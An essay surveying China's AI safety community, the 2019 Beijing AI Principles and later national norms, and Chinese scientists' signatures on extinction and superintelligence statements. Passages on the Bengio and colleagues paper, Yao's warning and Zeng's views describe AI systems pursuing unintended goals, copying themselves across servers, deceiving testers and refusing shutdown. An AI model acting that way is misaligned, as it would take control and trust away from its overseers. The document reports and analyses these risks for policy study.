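# AI safety norms and statements of China's AI research community

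## Who the Chinese AI research community is and what would count as a norm

Most of the laboratories that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that run on them, are in China and the United States. Since 2019, when a group of Beijing institutions issued the Beijing AI Principles, Chinese scientists and companies have written codes of conduct for AI, signed warnings that it could cause human extinction, and agreed with Western colleagues on things an AI system must never do. Finding out whether the people who signed these texts expect one another to act on them, and whether anything happens to those who don't, is much harder than collecting the texts. The answer matters for whether the two rival states could limit a dangerous technology together, because rules their researchers already share would give the governments a starting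 point.

### The institutions

Much of the Chinese discussion of severe AI risk involves people at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the country's leading school of science and engineering. Tsinghua employs Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council (China's cabinet); and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who runs a centre on international security. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Tsinghua as the core of CnAISDA, the network that represents China among other countries' AI safety institutes. The network's phone number and address are both at the university. Yao is one of the most outspoken Chinese figures on AI risk, and his undergraduate programme also trains people who go on to work at some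 of the leading AI start-ups.

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, has written about machine superintelligence since 2015. Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI and ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body that runs its own research institutes. He also sits on a national committee for AI governance and directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing.

Huang also chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed nonprofit founded in 2018 that was among the first organisations in China to develop large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations and makes joint work awkward. BAAI's counterpart in the south is Shanghai AI Laboratory, led by Zhou Bowen, who spent over a decade at IBM. The essay *What do Chinese scientists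 think about risks from AI?* rates the laboratory among China's most active producers of safety research.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the ministries that push for fast adoption of AI. CAICT also tests models for safety and gets companies to take part through the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry guides. Ding notes in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that some of these tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that CAICT reports most of the results anonymously. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell which company's model failed.

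The community also includes companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) are internet giants that train models partly for their own products. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are younger, smaller and known mainly for their models. Chinese developers often release strong models with open weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Nobody can undo such a release, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that argues for releasing models in tiers, warns that others can retrain the model to get round its safeguards. These models are no longer second-rate. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 took a day in July 2026 to displace Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard.

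Professors and company engineers in China mix more than their American counterparts do, so it makes sense to treat them as one community. The US researcher Nathan Lambert visited laboratories in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in April 2026. Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026), a Chinese account of the trip, reports that he found researchers in their early twenties deeply involved in core projects, and far closer ties between industry and academia than in the US, especially among the start-ups clustered around Tsinghua.

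Much of what English-speaking readers know about AI safety in China comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that describes itself as a social enterprise. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers regulations, technical papers and diplomatic talks every few weeks. The firm also publishes a long report on the state of the field and runs a platform that tests models for severe risks. *Kwan Yee Ng*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of a senior Concordia staff member, describes her work as projects to promote international cooperation on AI safety. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the firm's discussions in the US included the possibility of coordinating an international slowdown. An organisation with that purpose will tend to notice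 evidence that cooperation is possible. Others can check its counts of papers and groups, which are often the only ones available, but its judgements of how seriously China takes AI safety need a second source.

### What researchers need from the party-state

All of these bodies depend on the Communist Party and the government it runs, though for different things.

AI safety researchers in China have little funding outside universities and state laboratories. Concordia AI identified 28 key groups doing frontier safety research in the country, and 20 of them are at universities, whose presidents are generally Party officials. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites the writer Nick Corvino, who describes independent safety researchers as having "basically no money", though nobody has published a figure for what they receive. Chinese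 law makes foreign charity hard to use as a substitute. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner and send the money through the partner's bank account. Since 2023 the Charity Law has also stated that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership.

Before companies can legally launch a model in China, they must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Party's internet regulator, and meet that regulator's standards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, reports that a set of these standards from March 2025 requires developers to guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls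 on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) reports that regulators also consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July 2026 while weighing controls on the export of advanced models.

Academics value their access to officials. Chinese leaders rely on professors for technical expertise and for a sense of what foreigners are thinking, and Singer and colleagues describe academics as among the main channels through which policy ideas reach the leadership. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* records that by April 2026 three separate groups of legal scholars had drafted model AI laws for the government to consider. Scholars who want officials to keep listening to them have good reason to limit their criticism.

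*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* sensibly argues that prominent people will rarely contradict the Party line in public, and that some repeat messages officials have given them. Where the leadership has not made up its mind, though, experts have considerable room, and what they choose to say is some indication of what they think. The essay also disputes the suspicion that Chinese safety talk is a show for foreigners, since most of the remarks it collects come from Chinese-language speeches to Chinese audiences and were not publicized in English. It does allow that some experts talk about safety largely to look farsighted. There are also commercial motives. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field at Tsinghua and an early critic of unreliable AI, is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

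Observers disagree about how tightly the Party controls AI companies. *Red Lines* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that regards Chinese AI as a serious threat, claims that the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The essay on Chinese scientists argues that bureaucrats do not fully drive or control the firms. The filing system is evidence for CNAS's claim on anything that touches politics. On frontier risk, the state seems to tolerate what the firms do more than direct it. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* infers from the open release of models by DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in it. The state could still restrict such releases.

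Government agencies are also divided. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) sorts them roughly into those that want control, chiefly the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration, and those that want speed, chiefly the economic planners and the industry ministry. Scientists who worry about frontier risk appear to have far less authority than either group.

### One word for safety and security

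The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", as in accidents and machines that escape control, and "security", as in attack, crime and political stability. In the sentence "Every large model must pass an *anquan* assessment before release", the grammar allows either meaning, and the writer may well intend both. If *anquan* means safety, engineers have to check that the model will not escape its operators' control or help a novice make a pathogen. If it means security, someone has to check that hackers cannot subvert the model and that it will not produce text the Party regards as a threat.

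Ding translates *anquan* as "safety/security" in the title of a CAICT study, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. Singer and colleagues also use both words for the *anquan* evaluations that providers must carry out under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, and they add that these evaluations mainly serve to keep out politically sensitive content. In a 2024 decision, the Party leadership set the goal of an *anquan* supervision system for AI but did not specify which risks it meant.

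Some of the most powerful readers of the Chinese word for both "safety" and "security" think first of political security. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, including a threat to the security of the political regime. The overlap between safety and security can also help people who fear catastrophe. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that a scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai has argued for treating existential risk from AI as a national security issue, which would place it in an area where the Chinese state spends freely. Whether Chinese and Western signatories mean the same thing by "safety" is disputed, and translating the Chinese word as "safety" alone takes a side in that dispute.

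### Statements, commitments and norms

A norm is a group's shared expectation about what its members should do, backed by some penalty for breaking it. The penalty can be mild, such as a journal rejecting a paper or colleagues no longer inviting the offender.

A statement is a text in which people declare what they believe or what they think ought to happen. It is at most evidence of a norm, because people can sign one sincerely without changing how they work. A commitment is a promise about the signer's own future conduct, specific enough that others could tell if the signer broke it. Restraint means delaying, limiting or forgoing the development or release of an AI system because of its risks. A company that delays a model because it is short of chips is not showing restraint in this sense.

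Two terms recur in the texts. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. A red line is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never have, or a limit that developers must never cross. An example would be a ban on systems that copy themselves without human approval.

Published documents can omit norms that researchers follow and state norms that they don't. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, which, if true, is careful conduct that it has not publicly documented. Obeying the law is also different from following a norm. Filtering out talk of Taiwanese democracy shows that a developer fears the regulator, but it isn't evidence of what researchers expect of one another.

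### Five tests

Comparing Chinese and Western documents to see whether they agree is the easiest check, but it proves the least. People with quite different plans can endorse the same sentence about extinction if it is short enough.

Chinese and Western statements on AI safety may use similar words to mean different things. Seventeen Chinese companies have signed a pledge on AI *anquan* ("safety" or "security") that resembles Western promises about catastrophic risk, but Colville found that ten of them had also contributed to the standards that put core socialist values first. Lee similarly asks whose control the phrase "human control" refers to.

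The dangers scientists research and how they rank them are better evidence of a norm than the statements they sign. Researchers can agree that a danger exists but disagree about what to do about it now. For example, *AI Safety in China #24*, by Concordia AI, reports that one major state-affiliated think tank accepts that advanced AI could escape control but makes this a medium-to-low priority because it thinks the event is unlikely in the near term.

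Evidence that conduct follows a stated norm would include published test results, postponed releases, and safety staffing. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimates that each of the main Chinese AI companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. This figure is rough at best, as CMLKevin and Sun were seeking donations for their own safety work when they wrote it. Motives are also hard to judge from outside. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes limited access to leading chips for both training models and evaluating their safety, so a slow release or a thin safety report might reflect a shortage of hardware rather than any principle.

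*Would the norm hold if a rival kept racing?* In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who writes the low-level code that makes chips run fast, published a blog post about watching AI get closer to mastering his speciality. He reasoned that even if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of a model, other companies' models would advance and end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu was writing about the loss of his craft, not about catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to any researcher who thinks a system is too dangerous to build and expects a competitor to build it regardless. American researchers have the same worry about China. Ng, who took part in Concordia's talks in the US that autumn, said they were especially curious whether China would consider slowing down if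 the US agreed to do so too.

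## The 2019 Beijing AI Principles and the codes around them

In May 2019, BAAI published the Beijing AI Principles, fifteen short paragraphs on how people should develop, use and govern AI. Zeng Yi led the drafting, and China's leading universities endorsed the result. The principles include a clause on avoiding an AI arms race, though seven years later Liu Shengyu wrote that he had no choice but to join the race.

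Zeng had prepared by studying existing codes. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets of principles from companies, governments and research bodies. Nearly all were Western or Japanese, and the only Chinese set was a project of Zeng's own. The researchers chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy and safety, used software to add words of similar meaning, and identified which topics each set covered. Most sets left out artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. The researchers recommended planning for both well in advance. They also wanted future codes to aim at harmony between humans and AI, treating both as "cognitive living systems". The Beijing text included both ideas.

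BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* gives the release date as 25 May 2019. Some sources give 28 May, but Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) appeared on 26 May and dates the release to the day before. Tsinghua, Peking University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the Principles on the day of release, as did an industry alliance whose members include Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The technology news site TechNode lists those three companies as individual endorsers, which would be a stronger commitment than membership of the alliance, but BAAI's list names only the alliance.

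The Principles are not a government document and are not legally binding. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government back BAAI, and TechNode guessed that the ministry had very likely approved the text, but the State Council neither wrote nor endorsed it.

### The fifteen principles

Seven of the principles are for AI researchers and developers, who should do good for society and nature, serve humanity, think through the effects of their products, control risks, make systems fair and explainable, include people who tend to be neglected in AI, and share the benefits. Three principles concern use. Users should understand a system well enough to avoid misusing it, and the people it affects should give informed consent and have access to training. The last five, on governance, cover jobs, cooperation across borders, revising rules as the technology changes, writing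 more detailed guidelines, and planning for the long term.

Much of this could appear in any company's code. The principles that matter most for restraint are Control Risks, Long-term Planning, Harmony and Cooperation, and Open and Share.

Under the "Control Risks" principle, developers should keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of their systems, so that the data, the system and its surroundings stay safe. The principle sets no minimum level for any of these qualities, so a laboratory can release a system it can barely control and still comply, as long as it keeps working to improve control.

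The Long-term Planning clause names AGI and superintelligence, the two subjects that Zeng had found missing from most other codes. Its wording is weak, though, because research on the risks "should be encouraged" and strategic designs "should be considered", but the clause doesn't specify by whom. A researcher could comply fully while building superintelligence as fast as possible. Zeng later went much further, signing both a call to pause giant AI experiments and a statement on AI risk, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

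The principles address racing in the Harmony and Cooperation clause, under which institutions and countries should build a shared system of governance "so as to avoid malicious AI race" and cope with the effects of AI together in the spirit of "Optimizing Symbiosis". In an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, the technology adviser Danit Gal reports Zeng's explanation that this phrase comes from the Chinese philosophical idea of harmony, in which forms of life evolve together instead of competing. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, argues in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (June 2021) that "harmony" and the "community of common destiny" in the preamble are parts of a political project to keep the regime stable and promote its interests abroad. The argument is strong for the second phrase, which is standard official language, but "harmony" seems to be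 mostly Zeng's, since he had built an earlier set of principles of his own on it.

The clause is hard to apply. Because it mentions only a "malicious" race, it allows one that the participants consider well meant, and most would describe theirs that way. It also gives no guidance to a laboratory whose rivals refuse to cooperate, which was Liu's problem.

The Open and Share principle encourages open platforms, so that nobody monopolises data and all regions and industries get a chance to develop. In 2019 this was mainly a point about fairness. It became awkward once Chinese companies began releasing powerful open-weight models, because the principle has no exception for systems that are dangerous to share. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the first authoritative Chinese discussion of open-weight risks to a framework published about six years after the Principles.

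The Beijing AI Principles explicitly call for going slowly only where jobs are concerned. The principle on Optimizing Employment says people should take a "cautious attitude" to promoting AI applications that could have a huge impact on human work. No principle recommends the same caution for systems that might escape human control.

### The eight principles of June 2019

On 17 June 2019 a national expert committee published a second list, the Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence. The Ministry of Science and Technology had set up the committee that March. New America's *Translation* (2019) names Xue Lan as chairman and Zeng as one of the seven members, along with Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen (then at the e-commerce company JD.com) and Yin Qi of the facial-recognition company Megvii.

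The two lists differ in status but are easy to confuse, because they came out about three weeks apart, Zeng worked on both, and the same ministry backs both bodies. *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, records the June list as enacted by the central government. In 2021, MERICS called that list the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics.

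| | Beijing AI Principles | Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 May 2019 | 17 June 2019 |
| Issuer | BAAI, with universities, institutes and an industry alliance | Expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Length | Fifteen principles in three groups | Eight principles |
| Future systems | AGI and superintelligence by name | "Increasingly advanced AI" |
| Racing | Cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race" | No clause |
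| Openness | Open platforms that share the benefits | "Open and orderly competition" |
| Obeying the law | No clause | Developers and users must do so strictly |

The June list therefore includes neither superintelligence nor the race. It keeps the study of future dangers in its last principle, agile governance, under which researchers should continue to anticipate the risks of more advanced AI. Technology Times reports that Zeng drew attention to this long-term element when the list came out. The list also keeps international cooperation, but "with full respect for each country's principles and practices", so each government can keep its own approach.

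It is unclear why the stronger wording disappeared. The committee may have wanted a shorter and more general text. The ministry was also leading a national plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so its officials had little reason to endorse a warning against racing.

In the copy of the Chinese original at Sun Yat-sen University (2024), the fifth of the June principles has the heading *anquan kekong* (安全可控). New America translates it as "secure/safe and controllable", keeping both meanings of *anquan*. The engineering sense is fairly prominent here because the rest of the paragraph is about making systems reliable, traceable and resistant to tampering. The first principle is more political. It makes "societal security" a premise of AI development, and MERICS takes this to mean stability as the Party defines it, with the collective placed above the individual.

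On 31 May 2019, between the release of these two codes, the AI Industry Alliance published a third, a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline for companies. This alliance, which CAICT leads, is not the one that endorsed the Beijing Principles. New America's *Translation* of the pledge calls the alliance "pseudo-official" and notes that the pledge also uses *anquan kekong*, a phrase that fits the wider style of Chinese internet regulation. Of the three 2019 codes, this draft came closest to a means of enforcement. Gal singles out its tenth article, which calls for ethics reviews and for the industry to build up its own supervision.

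### Children and the 2021 norms

In 2020 BAAI published *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a set of principles that is stricter than the Beijing Principles. Companies that sell to families signed it by name, including the phone maker Xiaomi, the tutoring company TAL and the security firm 360. Megvii also signed. The children's principles call for higher standards of reliability and controllability in products for children because nobody yet knows how AI affects their minds and bodies. The Beijing Principles could have applied the same precautionary argument to superintelligence in 2019, but did not.

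The children's principles also call on governments to "severely punish" those who use AI to violate children's rights. Others would have to write the laws that impose this punishment, and the principles themselves set no penalty for endorsers who ignore them.

On 25 September 2021 the national committee released its Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which it presented as a detailed implementation of its eight principles from 2019. The six basic norms and eighteen specific ones apply to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, including officials who make AI policy. One basic norm, in the translation that accompanies CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), requires that people "ensure that AI is always under human control" and have the right to shut a system down at any time.

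The wording on control became much firmer between 2019, when developers were to keep improving controllability, and 2021, when they were to ensure control. Taken literally, the 2021 norm would forbid anyone to run a system that its operators could not reliably stop. But the committee listed this requirement with a person's right to decline an AI service or leave a conversation with one, which suggests that it was thinking about consumers at least as much as about AI systems that resist their developers. Under the norms, people should also neither underestimate nor exaggerate the ethical risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the document has no means of enforcement and no punishment for violators.

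### What the OECD and Asilomar texts share with Beijing's

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, announced its own AI principles on 22 May 2019, three days before BAAI announced the Beijing principles. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) compares the two texts and finds them remarkably similar. For instance, Beijing's "Control Risks" corresponds to the OECD heading on robustness, security and safety, and Beijing's demand for explainable systems corresponds to the OECD's transparency.

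Morley and colleagues called this agreement fragile. The codes use slightly different terms, so people who accept the same principle may mean different things by it. Because the principles have no legal force, any country or company can replace them with others when convenient. Their comparison also covered only Beijing's principles for research and development, so it left out the most unusual parts of the Beijing text, on racing and superintelligence, which come under governance.

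TechNode judged that the Beijing Principles had more substance than the OECD's, in part because they acknowledge the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Gal goes too far in calling their long-term outlook unique among global codes. Zeng's earlier survey found that most codes, but not all, ignored AGI and superintelligence, and OpenAI's 2018 charter is entirely about AGI.

Democracy is the main element of the OECD principles that is missing from the Beijing ones. MERICS finds it unsurprising that China stayed out of the OECD principles, given their emphasis on democratic values and human rights. The Beijing text does say that freedom and rights should be respected, but only "sufficiently". The Chinese government still signed the G20's non-binding AI principles, which drew on the OECD's.

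On long-term risk, the Beijing AI Principles are closest to the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 after a conference in California. Zeng and colleagues had studied the Asilomar text for their survey, and noted that it included "race avoiding" and urged great caution about self-improvement in advanced AI systems. The Beijing AI Principles include the first idea but not the second, although self-improvement is one of the main reasons to think that people could lose control of AI quickly. Zeng had written about the self-improvement passage five months earlier and must have known it was there.

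Zeng and colleagues also praised the Asilomar text for a smaller distinction, between transparency that helps people judge whether a decision was fair and transparency that makes a system safer and easier to control. The Beijing Principles leave this distinction out and include "transparency" only as a single word in a list about ethical design.

### Whether anyone changed what they did

The Beijing Principles have no monitoring body and no penalties. Endorsers do not have to report or publish anything, let anyone inspect their systems, or explain departures from the text. The Principles are therefore a statement, and only what people did afterwards can show whether there is a norm behind them.

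Critics made this complaint at once. In June 2019, TechNode called the Principles another list of "feel-good sentiments", though it made the same charge against Western codes. It thought the drafters were sincere, but its more serious objection was that they were hard to take seriously in a country where the state was using AI to watch ethnic minorities and nearly every large technology company was helping to build surveillance systems. In the month the Principles were released, Alibaba brought its smart-city system to Shanghai, with 1,100 facial-recognition cameras.

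The drafters do not seem to have answered such critics directly. The closest they came is the principle called Subdivision and Implementation, under which people in each field should write more specific guidelines and put them into practice. On this view, broad principles come first because people must agree on the purpose of detailed rules before they can write good ones. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) reports that when the June list came out, Zeng said many AI engineers had no training in judging the long-term effects of their work, so principles would affect practice only through education.

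This is a fair defence of a text from 2019, and it also lets readers check whether the drafters followed through. More detailed guidance came with the eighteen specific norms of 2021, but enforcement did not.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether the endorsers changed their practice. The nearest evidence is the MERICS report, which found that many Chinese technology companies researched AI ethics but few had turned their promises into concrete procedures. Megvii, which had helped found BAAI and had an executive on the ministry's committee, was a formal exception because it had created an ethics committee with a procedure for whistleblowers. But one of the foreign experts whom Megvii listed as a member said he had never joined, and MERICS could not establish that the committee had changed anything. MERICS also names Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking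 minorities, and reports that Alibaba developed facial recognition that could pick out Uighurs. Both technologies are hard to reconcile with the Beijing Principles, under which AI should not harm people and developers should reduce discrimination.

These cases concern surveillance, where the state is the customer and a company that refuses loses both income and the state's favour, so they are weaker evidence of how the same companies would treat a risk that the state also fears. But research on codes elsewhere gives little reason for optimism. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a literature review, cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, computing's main professional society. The code made no difference to the ethical decisions of people developing software.

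Chinese companies did change course in that period when they faced consequences for their conduct. In August 2019 the face-swapping app ZAO angered users over privacy almost as soon as it came out. Regulators told the company behind it to fix the problem, and WeChat, the country's dominant messaging service, restricted access to the app. Soon afterwards the authorities required online services to label audio and video made with deep learning.

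## Chinese scientists who signed warnings about extinction and superintelligence

The Beijing AI Principles only required people to plan for superintelligence. Between 2023 and 2025, Zeng Yi, who had led the drafting of the Principles, and a small group of other Chinese scientists signed much blunter statements. One compares the danger from AI to nuclear war, and another calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence.

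### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to show experts who had them how many others shared them.

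TechNode reported that the statement had more than 370 signatories at release and named three from China: Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu and dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua; and Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The Center for AI Safety's longer list includes at least five more people with posts at mainland institutions: Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, Qin Hongwei of the facial-recognition company SenseTime, Zhang Hongyi of ByteDance, and Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI. The Center doesn't date the signatures, so TechNode may have missed some of these in May 2023. ByteDance also employs researchers abroad, so Zhang Hongyi may not have been working in China.

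The eight names are a small share of the several hundred on the list. Andrew Yao, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo are not on it, and neither is the head of any Chinese company that builds frontier models, though the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains that staff verified signatures by email or personal contact, and the Center, a San Francisco nonprofit, probably had few contacts among Chinese executives. Some of those missing may have refused to sign, and others may never have heard from the Center.

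The statement also doesn't prescribe any specific action. A company can agree that reducing the risk of extinction is a priority and still train the world's largest model, as several signatories' companies did.

### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from two months earlier, is much more specific. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories would not stop. Laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

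Zeng, Huang and Cai signed this letter. Cai told the South China Morning Post (*Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*) that people had only a couple of years left to prepare and could not simply pray that a smarter AI would have compassion for them. Other signatories had different worries. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, talked about students using ChatGPT for coursework. A reprint in Communications Today, *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, quotes Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology, who wanted big companies to coordinate better and did not agree with everything in the letter.

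A Chinese scientist risked little by supporting the pause in 2023. No Chinese laboratory had a model better than GPT-4, so the pause would have stopped OpenAI and its American rivals while everyone else caught up. Supporting it was also politically safe, since the state-run China Daily published an opinion piece in favour. The founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 dismissed the idea, according to the South China Morning Post. No pause followed. Huang claimed in 2025 that the letter was why GPT-5 had not yet come out. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rightly calls this implausible, given how many other major models OpenAI had released by then.

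*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) is a research paper and the most detailed of the four texts. It explains how people might lose control of AI and what to do about it. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Four of the 25 authors work at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan at Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi at the East China University of Political Science and Law.

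They argue that the reward signal used in training only approximates what developers want, so an AI system can learn a goal that nobody intended. A sufficiently capable system could pursue that goal by winning people's trust, acquiring money and copying itself across servers around the world, until nobody could stop it. They also argue that people could lose control without any scheming by AI. Companies and armies that pay people to check an AI's decisions will be slower and more expensive than those that don't, so competition pushes all of them to stop checking.

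Bengio and colleagues want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They want outside auditors to have deep access to frontier models from the start of development, and they put the burden of proof on developers to make a structured case that a system's risks are acceptable. They say governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Until such rules exist, they want companies to commit to specific safety measures that apply if a model turns out to have a specific dangerous ability.

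Chinese companies fall far short of this, if the estimate of five to ten safety staff at each of the main ones is roughly right. But people in China could read what the four Chinese authors were demanding, because Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024), a notice celebrating Xue's part in the paper, included a full Chinese translation. Putting one's name to a paper this detailed is also better evidence of a considered view than endorsing one sentence.

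The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is also short but makes the strongest demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. By 2026 more than 134,000 people had signed. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories.

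The head of a Chinese company may also have signed this statement. The Future of Life Institute lists a "Peng Zhang" among the AI executives who signed, without naming his company, and Zhipu's chief executive is named Zhang Peng. If he is the signatory, he seems to be the only head of a leading Chinese developer to have signed any of the four texts.

Signatories of the superintelligence statement disagree about what they asked for. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, told The Decoder that it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, but the text uses the word "prohibition". The statement also does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would measure public support in a country without free elections.

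### Why Zeng and Yao are worried

Zeng has explained his views more often than any other Chinese signatory. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. On the long-term risk, he said that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that finding one might take decades. In a 2024 interview quoted by MIRI, he said that such a system would see humans as humans see ants. At a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

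Zeng gave a fuller argument in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. He said superintelligence would not be a tool like earlier technologies, because it could think independently and better than people. Even a small difference between its goals and human values could be catastrophic. Developers currently teach models human values largely by having people rate their answers, and Zeng expects this to fail for a system far more capable than the people rating it. He concluded that it was "better to slow down a bit" and build a foundation for safety.

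Zeng prefers an unusual solution, in which superintelligence develops its own empathy, altruism and moral intuition instead of depending on rules imposed from outside. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 norm that AI must always stay under human control, which came from a national committee he sits on. A machine that acts on its own moral intuition may refuse orders, including orders to shut down. Zeng would presumably answer that people cannot control a superintelligence anyway and can only hope to influence its character.

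MIRI cites Yao's warning from June 2025 that large models will start deceiving people when they are clever enough, and that existential risks therefore need attention. The *Science* paper he co-wrote explains why deception matters. Developers judge a model's safety mostly by its behavior in tests. A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well until its release, and the tests would then show very little about its safety.

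### What a signature commits a scientist to

None of the four texts creates a duty for the signatory's employer. When a research director at SenseTime signs, SenseTime has promised nothing.

Huang's case shows how little may follow from signing a warning. He signed the pause letter while leading BAAI. In 2025 he said the right response to danger was to speed up defences without restricting capabilities, comparing this to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear that is too sharp. He has also called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, though he doubted it would happen. According to the essay on Chinese scientists, BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research.

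Signatures do show personal belief, at some risk to a scientist's reputation. Most people in China are optimistic about AI, and colleagues may well dismiss a professor's talk of extinction as science fiction. But the professional risk seems to have been small. Yao, Xue and Zeng each signed at least one of the four texts, and all three now help lead CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment finds the network's claim of government support credible, though the exact relationship is unclear.

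The signatories are mostly professors, and few decide what a company trains. Among the Chinese signatories of the extinction statement, only Qin and Zhang Hongyi work for large Chinese AI companies. Staff at American laboratories, by contrast, signed their own letter in July 2026 about how fast the technology was advancing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that its signatories did not want a pause now but did want the option of one later.

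### Senior scientists with other views

Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, thinks safety and capability should improve at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of one against the other would be a line at 45 degrees. Zhou has mainly used the law to argue for more safety research, though taken literally it would require a developer whose safety work had fallen behind to hold back its next model.

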